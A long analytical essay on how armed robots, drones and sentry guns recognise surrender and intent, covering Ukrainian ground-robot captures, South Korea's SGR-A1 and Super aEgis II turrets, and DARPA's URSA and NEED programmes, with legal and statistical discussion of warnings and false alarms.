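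The ground robot carried explosives that could destroy the dugout, but it could not guard anyone. Separate aerial drones let the operators read the sign and then reply. The written sentence left almost no doubt about what the men meant, while raised hands at the entrance to a smoking dugout might have been less clear. To make the sign, the men needed cardboard, something to write with and enough time between the two robots. In January 2026, according to the Lowy Institute, the same brigade released footage of a robot with twelve anti-tank mines attacking Russian troops sheltering in a building. Anyone inside would have found it much harder to show a sign to a drone outside.

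### Three men and a machine gun

On 27 January 2026 the Ukrainian company DevDroid published a video of its Droid TW-7.62, a robotic ground vehicle with a machine gun. In the video, three Russian soldiers approach the robot one at a time with their arms raised, take off their gear and lie down beside it. One of them is covered in blood, according to The Week's *Ukrainian robot Droid TW-7.62 capturing Russian soldiers in battle fields* (2026).

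Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot "an autonomous combat machine" and the capture the first of its kind, but later says that the robot works "under remote supervision". DevDroid said that "the mission was completed remotely", and dev.ua's *Ukrainian NRK Droid TW-7.62 captured three Russians at once* credits the capture to the robot's operator. Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* also calls the vehicle remotely operated, and says the 3rd Assault Brigade carried out the operation near the town of Lyman.

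The confusion comes from the robot's software, which can detect people, lock on to them and track them as they move. These functions save the operator work, but they do not make the robot an autonomous weapon if a person still decides when to fire. Accounts of other missions suggest that a person makes that decision. In razomua.media's *Robot Droid TW-7.62 killed two Russian soldiers at 300 m*, an operator of the same model found the target remotely and opened fire. A larger model, the TW 12.7, defended a road junction for 45 days in 2025. A drone overhead spotted Russian movements and sent targeting data to the robot's operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). An operator almost certainly controlled the gun in January too, although DevDroid has not identified the operator or said what they could see and hear.

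More Ukrainians may have been involved than the video suggests. DevDroid's head of research, Oleg Fedorishin, later said that military units do not usually give the company full details. He presumed that Ukrainian soldiers were nearby and aerial drones were watching, according to Charter 97's *Ukrainian Robots Take Russians Captive On Their Own* (2026), which relays an interview with Business Insider. He also said that this was not the only such surrender. Charter 97 reports that the three men lay down on command, but not whether the command came from a loudspeaker, a drone or a person shouting.

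Fedorishin gave a good reason for sending a robot to meet surrendering soldiers. A man who appears to have given up may open fire or set off a grenade at the last moment, which Fedorishin said had happened to Ukrainian troops. If he does this to a robot, he destroys "a piece of metal", so holding fire by mistake does much less harm. Armies that fear feigned surrender tend to shoot sooner, as American troops did in Iraq in 2003. An operator who is in no danger can wait longer and should therefore miss fewer genuine surrenders. Some danger remains because a soldier must eventually search the prisoners, but by then they have taken off their gear and are lying on the ground.

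### Men who did not know it was a robot

In another case, some Russian fighters on the Huliaipole front in south-eastern Ukraine surrendered when they heard a machine gun close by, not knowing it was on a ground robot. Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot covered them with their own weapons and led them away. A soldier with the call sign Mengel, who heads combat training in Ukraine's 131st Separate Reconnaissance Battalion, described the surrender in Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot*.

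These soldiers were close enough to handle the surrender as infantry normally would. Mengel does not say who fired the robot's gun. The Russians' mistake made no legal difference, since a fighter surrenders to the opposing force and does not need to know who or what has been shooting at him. But having people behind the robot made a practical difference. If nobody had been nearby when the Russians raised their hands towards the sound of the gun, whether anyone saw them would have depended on where the robot's camera was pointing.

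Mengel also says his side is keen to take prisoners because they go into what Ukraine calls the exchange fund, the pool of captured Russians it can trade for its own people. This gives operators a non-legal reason to spare a surrendering soldier. Ukraine's interest in prisoners also produces headlines that are easy to misread. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) describes a DevDroid robot carrying a Russian soldier away from the front in early January 2026, but Ukrainian forces had already captured him and used the robot only to transport him.

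### The position Zelensky announced

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that "for the first time in the history of this war" unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position. He said that the Russians there had surrendered and that Ukraine had used no infantry and lost nobody, but he did not say where or when this happened. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggested that he meant an operation north of Kharkiv in December 2025, in which a National Guard brigade called Khartiia used about 50 aerial drones and armed ground robots. The Wall Street Journal watched footage of that assault but did not report any surrender, and the brigade told the newspaper that its soldiers found Russian corpses when they entered the position.

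The July 2025 operation fits Zelensky's description better. It involved ground robots, aerial drones, a captured position and Russians who surrendered. The 3rd Assault Brigade had announced it in almost the same words, "without infantry and without casualties", in a statement quoted in *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025). If Zelensky meant this operation, the news in April was nine months old, and it was drone operators who saw the surrender signal, when they read the cardboard sign. He may instead have meant an operation that Ukraine has not made public.

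Most of these claims to be first can be true together because they are about different things. The surrender on Faylaka in 1991 was probably the first to an unmanned aircraft. The 3rd Assault Brigade called the July 2025 assault the first confirmed success by unmanned platforms alone, and it is the earliest of these cases in which soldiers gave up to avoid a ground robot. According to the Lowy Institute, the January 2026 surrender near Lyman was probably the first recorded to a "remotely piloted" ground vehicle. This holds only if the July surrender does not count, for instance because an aerial drone led those men away, whereas the three men near Lyman walked up to the robot itself. There is no good evidence for Euromaidan Press's claim of a first surrender to an autonomous robot.

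### Bigger robot assaults

In October 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps announced that it had captured more than 250 Russians in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in the Donbas region. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that the corps dropped robots with heavy guns from the air more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled them from distant command centres. CNN could not verify the claims. The corps' video shows a long line of prisoners walking through a forest under human guard. The prisoners spoke of eating bark and grass. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Third Army Corps Captures 250+ Russian Troops in Operation Vivaldi*, the Ukrainian commander, Andrii Biletskyi, partly attributes the surrenders to a breakdown of command in several Russian regiments. The robots helped bring about the surrenders by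 clearing routes and finding weak points for infantry, but there is no sign that the 250 men surrendered to the robots themselves.

A month later, Ukraine attacked with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). If such an attack succeeded, the defenders would have nobody in front of them to surrender to. The operators could watch them by camera and hold them at gunpoint with the robots, or lead them out with a drone, as in July 2025. On the strict view of custody, however, a surrender to such a force would have no legal effect.

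### Attacks on people who have surrendered

A clearer gesture or a sharper camera might prevent a surrender from being missed, but it will not stop a soldier or drone operator who recognises the surrender and attacks anyway. *Russia Executed at Least 345 Surrendered Soldiers*, published in August 2026 by UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, counts at least 345 Ukrainian soldiers whom Russian forces killed after they had surrendered, and another 375 who died in captivity. The count covers killings by any means, so it does not show how often drones were used. Still, a Ukrainian soldier who knows of such killings might doubt that raising his hands to a Russian drone would save him.

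Drones tend to leave a video record, which can show exactly what the operator saw. The American log of the 2007 Apache attack, by contrast, did not describe what the men did with their hands. Video would help a court decide whether an attacker should have recognised a surrender, if the army kept it and handed it over. But armies mostly publish the recordings that suit them. The 3rd Assault Brigade and DevDroid released theirs because the captures went well, and footage of a surrender that ended with an explosion would be much less likely to appear. The public cases therefore probably make surrendering to a drone look safer than it is.

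A Russian soldier who surrenders also has reason to fear his own side. Russia has blocked the hotline's numbers and threatened soldiers who call it. On 24 September 2022, six days after the hotline opened, Russia made voluntary surrender a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Командиры Провала warns that a prisoner exchange, the outcome Ukraine wants, guarantees a returning soldier neither his freedom nor his life. During the walk, Russian troops who see him leaving have a motive to shoot him, and Ukrainian troops who don't know about the arrangement may take him for an attacker. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask how the drone operator's unit would mark him as protected for other Ukrainian forces, especially if he had to take a roundabout route. The procedure gives him no badge or signal to show that he is protected, so he depends on the operator's unit telling neighbouring units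 in time.

### Lost links and strikes after lock-on

An operator cannot judge a surrender if the connection to the machine fails. Ukrainian ground robots often use Starlink satellite terminals, but the Lowy Institute reports that crews still need backup radios and airborne relays against signal loss and jamming. One Ukrainian officer described conditions in which Russian drones and rough ground kept four out of five robots from reaching their destination. The hotline tells a surrendering soldier who loses the drone to wait for the next one, which is workable if he has instructions and a quiet place to wait, but no such rule covers a man lying in front of an armed robot that has stopped responding. He cannot tell whether its operator is thinking, has lost the video or has left. If he gets up just as the video returns, the operator may think he is escaping.

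Automatic terminal guidance creates a different problem. The operator of an attack drone with this function picks a target on the screen, and software then locks on to the image and steers the drone for the last stretch. The function exists mainly because jamming and low altitude often cut the operator's link to the drone just before impact. If a person raises his hands after lock-on, the software will keep tracking him unless someone has built it to recognise the gesture.

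After lock-on, the operator can call off the strike only if the link still works in both directions, the software accepts an abort command, and the operator is still watching. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, during which the operator has to notice the target's raised hands, understand them and react. If the link has already gone, which is the situation engineers designed lock-on for, the operator's last chance to recognise a surrender is at the moment of lock-on. The legal question is then whether the operator had reason at that moment to expect that the target might give up.

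*The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race*, published by Articles of War, reports that Ukraine claimed in 2023 to be already using autonomous drones that hit Russian targets without human oversight. A soldier who raised his hands to one of these drones, as the men in the videos did, would have no human operator to see the gesture and acknowledge his surrender.

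## Sentry guns that challenge an intruder: South Korea's SGR-A1

Unlike a person beneath an attack drone in its last seconds of flight, someone walking up to a guard post usually has a chance to explain himself, because the sentry calls out and demands a password before deciding whether to shoot. In the 2000s South Korea helped fund the SGR-A1, a gun that could do part of a sentry's job on the border with North Korea. Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's defence and security-camera company, developed it with Korea University.

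The SGR-A1 was meant for the Demilitarised Zone (DMZ), a strip about 250 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide that separates the two Koreas. Guarding it takes many conscripts, and South Korea's falling birth rate meant there would be fewer of them (The Register, *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ*, 2007).

### From detection to fire

The Commerce Ministry unveiled the robot on 28 September 2006. According to Redmond magazine's *S. Korea Unveils Armed Robot Guards* (2006), the ministry said it could tell people from vehicles at up to 2 kilometres by day and 1 kilometre at night, sound an alarm, and fire a machine gun or rubber bullets. It could also identify an enemy by password at up to 10 metres. A deputy minister, quoted in Engadget's *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* (2006), stressed that one unit combined surveillance, tracking, firing and voice recognition.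 DMZ War's *DMZ Tech & Robots* reports that the robot weighed 117 kilograms, stood 1.2 metres high and tracked targets with daylight and infrared cameras at up to 4 kilometres by day and 2 kilometres by night.

Put together, these accounts give roughly the following procedure:

1. Scan the area for anything that moves.
2. Decide whether it is a person. If it is an animal or some other harmless object, go back to scanning.
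3. Track the person and alert the command centre.
4. When the person is about 10 metres away, demand the access code.
5. If the code is right, let the person pass.
6. If the code is wrong or missing, sound the alarm, fire rubber bullets or fire the machine gun.

Someone walking across open ground would need more than 20 minutes to get from 2 kilometres away (step 2) to within 10 metres of the gun (step 4). An operator could watch for all of that time, far longer than most aircrews have, but the person could not prove who he was until he was within 10 metres. The procedure also has no step for someone who stops and raises both hands but does not know the code.

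Sources disagree on whether the robot could speak. The Register found no sign in Samsung's material of a warning before firing, and thought the machine lacked speakers and microphones. The ministry's announcement suggests that it could speak, as does a report by the technology site vnunet.com, quoted in OC Weekly, which describes a microphone and speakers for exchanging passwords with troops. Samsung's material probably left the feature out, since the Defence Ministry still listed voice recognition when it tested the robots on the border in 2010.

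### How well a machine can check a password

In *Voice Code Verification System Supporting Multi-Modal Speech Interaction Using ASR and TTS*, the Korea University engineers Lee and Ko describe a password checker they built for an "intelligent surveillance guard robot". That phrase is almost exactly the government's name for the SGR-A1, so a connection is likely, but it is unproven because they do not mention Samsung. The system checks only whether the person has said the right password, not who is speaking. The guards can change the password every day.

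To do this, it compares the sound with the correct code and with a set of decoys. Some decoys replace syllables of the code with very different ones, some add syllables, and some contain only part of the code. In simplified form, the score is:

score = log P(sound | code) − average of log P(sound | decoy)

P is the probability the speech model assigns to that sound if the person was saying the word. The system accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the system rejects fewer people who know the code but accepts more who do not.

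Lee and Ko tested the checker on 63,280 recordings of single Korean words, made in silence, and then with added noise.

| Background | Correct codes refused | Wrong codes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| Babble of voices | about 9% | about 10% |
| White noise, speech 15 decibels louder | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| White noise, speech 10 decibels louder | 37.6% | 32.1% |
| White noise, speech 5 decibels louder | 51.8% | 36.2% |

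Heavy rain probably sounds more like white noise, which is a steady hiss, than like the babble. In the worst condition, the checker rejected more than half of the speakers who gave the right code.

Letting people try again helps only partly. If each attempt were independent, allowing three tries with no background noise would cut wrongful refusals from 7.7 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, but it would also raise an intruder's chance of getting through with the wrong words from 11 to about 29 per cent. These odds are acceptable if a refusal brings a soldier to have a look, but terrible if it brings machine-gun fire.

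### The claim that it recognises surrender

The SGR-A1 is also reputed to recognise raised arms as surrender, but this claim is hard to trace to anyone who built or used it. Redmond magazine's report of the ministry's announcement does not mention surrender, and neither does the Samsung sales literature quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest*. Lee and Ko deal only with speech. *A Study on Operational Concept of Military Guard and Surveillance Robots* (2008), by Seo, Lee and Hwang at the Korea Military Academy, includes a way to tell friend from foe among the technologies such robots would need, but its summary of those requirements does not mention surrender.

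The nearest thing to evidence that the SGR-A1 can recognise surrender is a 2007 photograph, which Human Rights Watch captions as showing the robot "during a test with a surrendering enemy soldier". Someone evidently staged a surrender in front of the gun. The software may have classified the man's posture, an operator may have seen him on a screen, or he may have been posing for the photographer. According to the caption, the robot fires "if a human grants the command", which suggests that recognising the surrender could have been the operator's job.

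The available evidence therefore shows only a staged surrender. It is unclear whether Samsung ever advertised automatic recognition, which postures it would have covered, at what distance it would have worked, or how often it would have failed. Other researchers have since measured how accurately software recognises gestures, but the caption gives no such figures for the SGR-A1.

### Could it fire without human approval?

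Other sources conflict on how autonomous the gun is. The vnunet.com report quoted in OC Weekly described robots that could "identify and shoot a target automatically" from more than 3 kilometres away. Researchers at California Polytechnic State University wrote in 2008 that a soldier could fire the gun or it could fire itself in a fully automatic mode. DMZ War says the machine is more of a remotely operated weapon than a robot, but that soldiers could program it to engage anyone coming from the north.

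However, The Register reported in 2007 that human overseers would receive an alert and decide how to respond. Samsung's sales literature, quoted by IFSEC Global, calls the SGR-1, the version on sale, a "remote controlled system". Its tracking could be automatic or manual, and Samsung Techwin's *Samsung SGR Series* lists firing control among the equipment connected to the control centre. Army Technology reported that in the 2010 border trial, heat and motion detectors alerted a command centre, where an operator could order the robot to fire. Samsung Techwin spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that year that the robots could not automatically fire at people they detected.

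The company's denial is weaker evidence than it looks. Stanford CIS's *The South Korean Sentry* argues that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to an autonomous function after the bad press about killer robots on the border, and concludes that "we cannot be sure" whether the robot had one. Still, accounts of the 2010 trial consistently describe a person in charge of the gun, so that installation was almost certainly remotely operated. The gun may have had an automatic mode that the army left switched off, or early reporters may have confused automatic tracking, which Samsung advertised, with automatic firing.

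### The Super aEgis II

DoDAAM, a company in Daejeon, South Korea, revealed a rival to the SGR-A1, the Super aEgis II, in 2010. StrategyPage (2011) reports that the gun's day camera could spot a person at 3,000 metres and its heat-sensing camera at 2,200 metres, and that human operators controlled whether it could fire.

*killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2016) describes a demonstration during a visit to the factory. The software put a red square around a moving vehicle, the gun turned to follow it, and a loudspeaker with a range of 3 kilometres called out in Korean, "Turn back or we will shoot." The operator had to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate manual command to fire. Jungsuk Park, a senior engineer, said that the original version had an automatic firing system, and that DoDAAM added the safeguards because every customer asked for them, fearing that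 the gun "might make a mistake". He said the company would advise a buyer against removing the safeguards but would ultimately build what the buyer wanted.

One engineer told the visitor that international law requires a warning before any shooting. This overstates the law of war, which generally does not require an attacker to offer an enemy fighter a chance to surrender. A warning is still useful because the person's response may show what they intend. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later developed this idea in its URSA programme.

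The SGR-A1's challenge requires a spoken answer at close range, whereas the Super aEgis II's warning tells the person to turn back. A camera can see that movement from kilometres away, with no need for a microphone or secret word. But someone who stands still with his hands up has not obeyed the warning, even though he has made the normal signal of surrender. The operator must then decide how to respond.

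### Why the border is the easiest place

A sentry gun on the DMZ has advantages that an armed drone lacks. It stays in one place, so its cameras always watch the same scenery, and its designers can ignore many of the power, communications and traction problems of mobile robots. Few people other than soldiers have reason to be there, and soldiers can learn the day's code before going on patrol. People on both sides speak Korean, so an intruder will normally understand the challenge, and Lee and Ko could build their checker around the 44 basic sounds they used to represent Korean.

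The SGR-A1's biggest simplification concerns intent. *Killer robots soldiers that never sleep* claims that a turret pointing the right way across the DMZ "can be sure" that anything moving there is an enemy. The suspicion has a basis, since North Korea has often sent commandos across, according to StrategyPage. Assuming that any intruder is an enemy lets the designers replace the very hard question of whether a person is dangerous with the much easier one of whether he knows the day's password.

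The early equipment struggled even with detection. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reports that South Korea halted plans to replace human guards along parts of the DMZ after a year-long test that ended in late 2007, because the sensors failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops trying to cross.

Conditions are also much less favourable at the other places these systems went. *Intelligent surveillance and security robot systems* (Kim, Bae and Huh, 2010) describes a Samsung Techwin installation at South Korea's Seosan oil reserve, where staff and contractors presumably come and go. DoDAAM sold the Super aEgis II to customers in the Middle East, for sites including three airbases in the United Arab Emirates and an armoury in Qatar. People near such places may speak many languages, and the turret could not tell friend from foe.

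### People who fail the challenge

A North Korean defector who reaches the southern side at night would understand the challenge but have no way of knowing the code. If he is a civilian, the law protects him whether or not he surrenders. If he is a soldier, he has to make his surrender clear, perhaps by dropping his rifle and raising his hands, but the password check takes no account of either action. His best hope is that the robot only sounds its alarm and a soldier comes to collect him. The Super aEgis II's warning would be worse for him, since obeying it means going back to the country he has just fled. Better recognition of uniforms might not help either. Park expected software to identify types of enemy by their uniforms within a decade, but a deserter wears the same uniform as a commando.

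A deaf person, or a soldier temporarily deafened by an explosion, may not know that anyone has spoken. If he keeps walking, the machine cannot distinguish him from someone defying it. A flashing light or an illuminated sign would give him a reason to stop, though he would still need some way of answering. Someone who can hear but cannot speak clearly may know the code and still fail to produce a sound that the checker accepts.

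A wounded person may be unable to speak, stand or turn back. If he cannot defend himself, Article 41 protects him even if he gives no signal. On a thermal camera, however, a wounded man dragging himself along the ground can look like an infiltrator crawling towards the post. Samsung's equipment could add to the confusion. IFSEC Global describes an optional acoustic device powerful enough to make intruders nauseous and drop to the ground, and they would then be unable to recite a password.

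Some people would not know the code, such as a lost civilian, a foreigner who speaks no Korean, or a South Korean soldier who left on patrol before the guards changed the word. A human sentry would probably recognise the soldier's voice or ask him which unit he belonged to. Lee and Ko's checker deliberately ignores who is speaking, so it would refuse the soldier. A North Korean commando who had overheard the new code would have a good chance of passing.

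None of these people has to be in danger if failing the challenge only alerts an operator, who can look at the picture and ask another question through the loudspeaker. Failing becomes dangerous when the operator treats it as proof of hostility, or when the machine fires automatically. Rubber bullets make a mistake less serious, but they could still badly injure someone 10 metres away.

### Present status

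In June 2010 South Korea installed an SGR-A1 unit costing 400 million won (about $330,000) at a guard post in the central part of the DMZ, according to Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010). The Defence Ministry called this a test and declined to give details. What happened afterwards is unclear. The account of the visit to DoDAAM calls Samsung's turret "now-defunct", but SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots* says it may still be on the border. The Hanwha group bought Samsung Techwin in 2014, so the company no longer has that name.

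DoDAAM said in the mid-2010s that it had sold more than 30 Super aEgis II turrets, with many in active use in the Middle East. It is doubtful that South Korea ever put them on permanent duty. StrategyPage reported in 2011 that the country was installing them along the DMZ, but a DoDAAM vice-president quoted by DMZ War described border duty only as a possibility, and the visitor to the factory mentions only tests there. South Korea's later plans for the border include a rail-mounted robot and an AI system that analyses video and sound. Dominguez and Cazalet describe both as surveillance systems in *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems*.

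## Judging intent by giving a warning: DARPA's URSA programme

A sentry on the Korean border can treat almost anyone who approaches as a likely enemy, but nearly everyone a city patrol meets lives or works there. In 2018 DARPA began looking for technology that could find the few hostile people among them, under a programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA). According to DARPA's programme summary, *URSA*, soldiers would supervise autonomous systems that detect hostile forces and positively identify them before any troops come into contact with them.

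A camera can show where someone is walking but not why. URSA's drones would therefore use a *probe*, a warning or request made to learn about a person's intent from the response. Learning about intent was a side effect of the Super aEgis II's warning but the main purpose of URSA's.

### The pedestrian near the base

GCN, a news site about government technology, published DARPA's example of how this would work. A fixed sensor near an overseas base detects someone crossing an urban intersection towards the base, away from the usual pedestrian routes. A drone with a loudspeaker delivers a warning, and the person runs into a neighbouring building. Later, someone comes out of a different door at the far end. The software confirms it is the same person and sends a second drone, which finds him heading for a restricted area again.

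The second drone releases a flash-bang, a non-lethal device that makes a loud noise and a bright flash, at a safe distance to get his attention. It then gives a sterner warning. A third drone flies directly in front of him and shines an eye-safe laser dot on him, but he does not change his gait or direction. URSA then alerts a human supervisor and sends a summary of its observations, the warnings, and the person's responses and location.

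A lot depends on correctly matching the person at the second door with the one who ran inside. Without a match, the second drone would be dealing with a stranger who had not ignored any warning. A wrong match would make it treat an innocent resident leaving his own building as the person who ignored the earlier warning, so the first warning he heard would come with a flash-bang.

Running indoors is also hard to interpret. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who managed the programme, said in FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019) that a drone might tell people it was not a good day to be outside and recommend that they go to the nearest building. The pedestrian in DARPA's example may have been following such advice. His last response is more telling, since even a deaf man would notice a drone in front of his face, though he might not know what he was supposed to do. DARPA's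 example does not cover a man who stops and raises his hands.

URSA was not a weapon, and DARPA said that people would make the final decision on whether to escalate the response to a perceived threat. In the example, though, the supervisor receives an alert only after the flash-bang. Root told FCW that "at no point is the autonomy doing this on its own". In Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*, he said the software would do more while suspicion was low and people would take over as it rose. If the software can set off a flash-bang before anyone takes over, the person who decides whether to shoot will be judging behaviour that the software provoked.

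### The checkpoint as a model

Root told Defense One that DARPA wanted to "replicate a traffic control point, but do so in the wild". His example was a van driving towards a checkpoint at 55 miles (89 kilometres) an hour. The soldiers have 15 seconds between seeing the van and the moment it could explode, during which it travels about 370 metres. In that time they have to decide whether it is carrying explosives or children.

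The two vans look the same from outside, so the soldiers test the driver. They put out a stop sign, then perhaps send up a flare or fire warning shots, and learn something from how the driver responds to each. Root accepted that a van full of children might drive past several signs. "But at some point," he said, the soldiers conclude that the driver has failed too many tests.

In June 2005 a vehicle carrying 11 civilians approached a checkpoint at Hurricane Point in Iraq. The Sociable's *Pentagon wants autonomous surveillance vehicles that can distinguish friend from foe* quotes the US military log, which WikiLeaks later published. According to the log, the vehicle "disregarded all hand and arm signals" and continued at high speed. When the guards fired warning shots, it accelerated. They fired at the grille to disable the engine, then at the driver. They killed seven of the civilians, including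 two children, and injured two others. The family had put the children on the floor, and the soldiers believed that the shots aimed at the grille had passed through the lower part of the vehicle.

It is unclear why the driver kept going. The driver may have missed or not understood the hand signals, then taken the warning shots for an attack and tried to escape. Parents who thought someone was shooting at them might well put their children on the floor. If so, the soldiers and the family misread each other. The soldiers took each burst of speed as a sign of an attack, and each new warning gave the driver another reason to speed up.

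The Sociable notes that the guards seem to have followed their procedure. Better discipline therefore probably would not have saved the family, because the procedure relied on the driver understanding the warnings.

### How much an ignored warning proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how far Root's tests can take a soldier. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from any trial. Suppose that one person in 100 is hostile, and that hostile people ignore a warning 80% of the time and everyone else 20% of the time. Hostile people are then four times as likely to ignore it. In terms of odds, the rule is:

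odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance that a hostile person ignores it ÷ chance that anyone else does)

The odds start at 1 to 99. One ignored warning raises them to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. If the responses are independent, a second raises them to 16 to 99, or about 14%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 people, of whom 100 are hostile. After one warning, 80 hostile people and 1,980 others have ignored it. After two, 64 hostile people and 396 others have ignored both. Most of the innocent people have now been cleared, but among those still under suspicion, the innocent outnumber the hostile by about six to one. Even after three ignored warnings, about 61% of those still under suspicion are innocent.

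Independence means that, among innocent people, ignoring the first warning makes someone no more likely to ignore the second. This would be roughly true if people missed warnings by chance, for instance because a lorry was passing. But a deaf man will not hear either message, and someone who does not know the language will not understand them. A person who freezes in fear at the first drone will probably freeze at the next one too. Repeating the warning to these people therefore gives little new information.

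The table shows how much this matters. In the middle column, a tenth of innocent people can never respond to a warning, and the rest ignore each warning by chance often enough that 20% of all innocent people ignore the first one. In the last column, every innocent person who ignores the first warning is unable to respond to any warning. Hostile people behave the same way in every column.

| Warnings ignored | Probability of hostility if responses are independent | If a tenth of innocent people can never respond | If a fifth can never respond |
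|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 39.3% | 4.9% | 2.5% |

In the last column, the probability that a person is hostile falls with each ignored warning. Some hostile people comply the second time, but people who are deaf or don't understand the warnings can't, so a growing share of those who ignore every warning are innocent. A guard who assumed that responses to successive warnings were independent would estimate the probability at 39% when the true figure was 2.5%.

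Root saw part of this problem. He told FCW that people might not respond because they were deaf or the street was noisy, and that the drone would then have to "seek a different method", such as a laser on the ground. Changing methods is much better than repeating the message more loudly, but a laser helps less with someone who does not know what the light means, and it may make matters worse for someone who is frightened.

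The ratio of four to one is also a guess, and the real one could be much lower. An attacker who realises that the drone is testing him can turn round, wait and come back by another street. In the example, obeying one warning lowers the estimated probability that someone is hostile from 1% to about 0.25%, so an attacker who obeys looks safer than a stranger who has not been tested. This resembles a false halt, except that the attacker only has to walk the other way.

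### Time gained and behaviour provoked

The programme's defenders could reply that soldiers already make these judgements, with less information and while ready to shoot. A guard at a checkpoint has 15 seconds to decide, but a drone can meet someone several streets away and, like the Ukrainian robots sent to meet surrendering soldiers, it can wait. Root wanted to give the soldier "a folder of information" before meeting someone, because the worst encounters are those that surprise both people. Civilians would also get a chance to leave, and Root preferred to describe URSA's purpose that way rather than as finding targets.

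The case for more time is strong. The family at Hurricane Point might have lived if something had stopped them a kilometre earlier. The benefit comes from the distance and the extra minutes, which a drone could provide by watching the road or by telling everyone on it that there was a checkpoint ahead. The driver's response to a warning still might not have been good evidence of intent.

The main objection is that a probe can cause the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Root said that a person having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone that got in his face, and he doubted that anyone could react to such a drone "other than with anger". He added that in real interrogations the angry suspects are often the innocent ones, who are furious at being caught up in the affair. Software that counted anger as a sign of hostility would then tend to flag the wrong people. "We could absolutely make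 the situation worse," he told FCW, and he worried that the drones might terrorise the population.

Root also slipped into this inference. After describing how civilians would have every chance to leave, he said that anyone left "would then have hostile intent". Moments later he said that someone who stayed outside might have a very good reason and need not be hostile. The second statement is much closer to the law. Daniels and Williams (2020) point out in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* that the law of war requires forces to treat people of unknown status as civilians. A known enemy fighter has to make a surrender clear, but a pedestrian does not have to prove that he is harmless and does not lose his protection by ignoring a loudspeaker.

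Letting software choose the probe could make the problem worse. If its only goal is to learn as much as possible, it may startle people because doing so works well. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) warns that a common method for planning under uncertainty can produce exploratory actions that are "too aggressive" for the people around the robot. DARPA has pursued the same idea on a larger scale with COMPASS, which I-Connect007's *Making Gray-Zone Activity More Black and White* describes as a programme to find the stimuli that would reveal most about an adversary's intentions and advise military planners on how to respond.

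### NEED and gentler probes

DARPA took up the objection in October 2020, when it asked for research proposals under the name Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality (NEED). "Dimensionality" refers to the many things a person in a busy street might be doing, most of them innocent. *DARPA to Seek Studies for Simplified Urban Operations* (Martin, 2020) reported that each two-phase project could receive up to $1 million.

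In the text quoted by The Sociable, DARPA criticised checkpoint guards' procedure because it answers each act of noncompliance with a more aggressive response, from hand gestures up to warning shots. It also argued that even a loudspeaker hail is escalatory. The hail changes how local people behave, which makes their intent harder to judge and the system more likely to mark harmless people as threats. This criticism also applies to URSA's own example, in which the drone begins by delivering a spoken warning.

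According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*, DARPA thought that threats were too rare, and city life too complicated, for software to tell who was dangerous from passive observation alone. If one person in 100 is hostile, even a system that is right 99% of the time about both hostile and harmless people will be wrong often enough that half of the people it flags will be harmless. DARPA therefore wanted a library of "engagements", actions by a drone or ground robot that would test a specific hypothesis about someone without raising tension.

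The Sociable gives the example of a person standing near an American installation, who may be waiting for a bus or watching the base. A robot could move into his line of sight. Someone watching the base would presumably move to see around it, while someone waiting for a bus would have less reason to. The test is gentler than a flash-bang and does not require a common language, but its result is weaker evidence, because a person waiting for a bus may also move to see whether the bus is coming, or because the robot has stopped in front of him.

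NEED had a sensible scoring method. DARPA would measure *sensitivity*, the share of hostile people the system catches, and *specificity*, the share of innocent people it clears, and compare both with the results of an unaided person who only watches. If the probes upset people so much that innocent behaviour started to look hostile, specificity would fall, and the comparison would show it. It is unclear what came of the research.

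### The ethics panel

URSA was unusual in bringing in outside critics before it hired any engineers. Root said a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and academics met quarterly to give written guidance. One adviser was Paul Scharre, who then directed the technology and national security programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre told Defense One he was comfortable with automation that presented facts to people, but less so with automation that made judgements, such as whether someone was a combatant.

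His distinction is useful but easy to blur on a supervisor's screen. "He kept walking north after the message" is a fact if the tracking is right, while "He ignored the warning" also assumes that he heard and understood it. A supervisor who reads the second sentence has already been given part of the judgement, even if the software never calls anyone hostile.

Owen Daniels and Brian Williams worked on the programme's legal and ethical questions at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US government. In their view, when software cannot clearly determine a person's status, it should check with an operator before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. Designers therefore have to leave the operator enough time to review the machine's decision. Daniels and Williams also warned that researchers knew too little about how reliably software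 recognises some kinds of human behaviour. Descriptions of a setting often relied on soldiers' anecdotes because data that captured its subtleties often did not exist.

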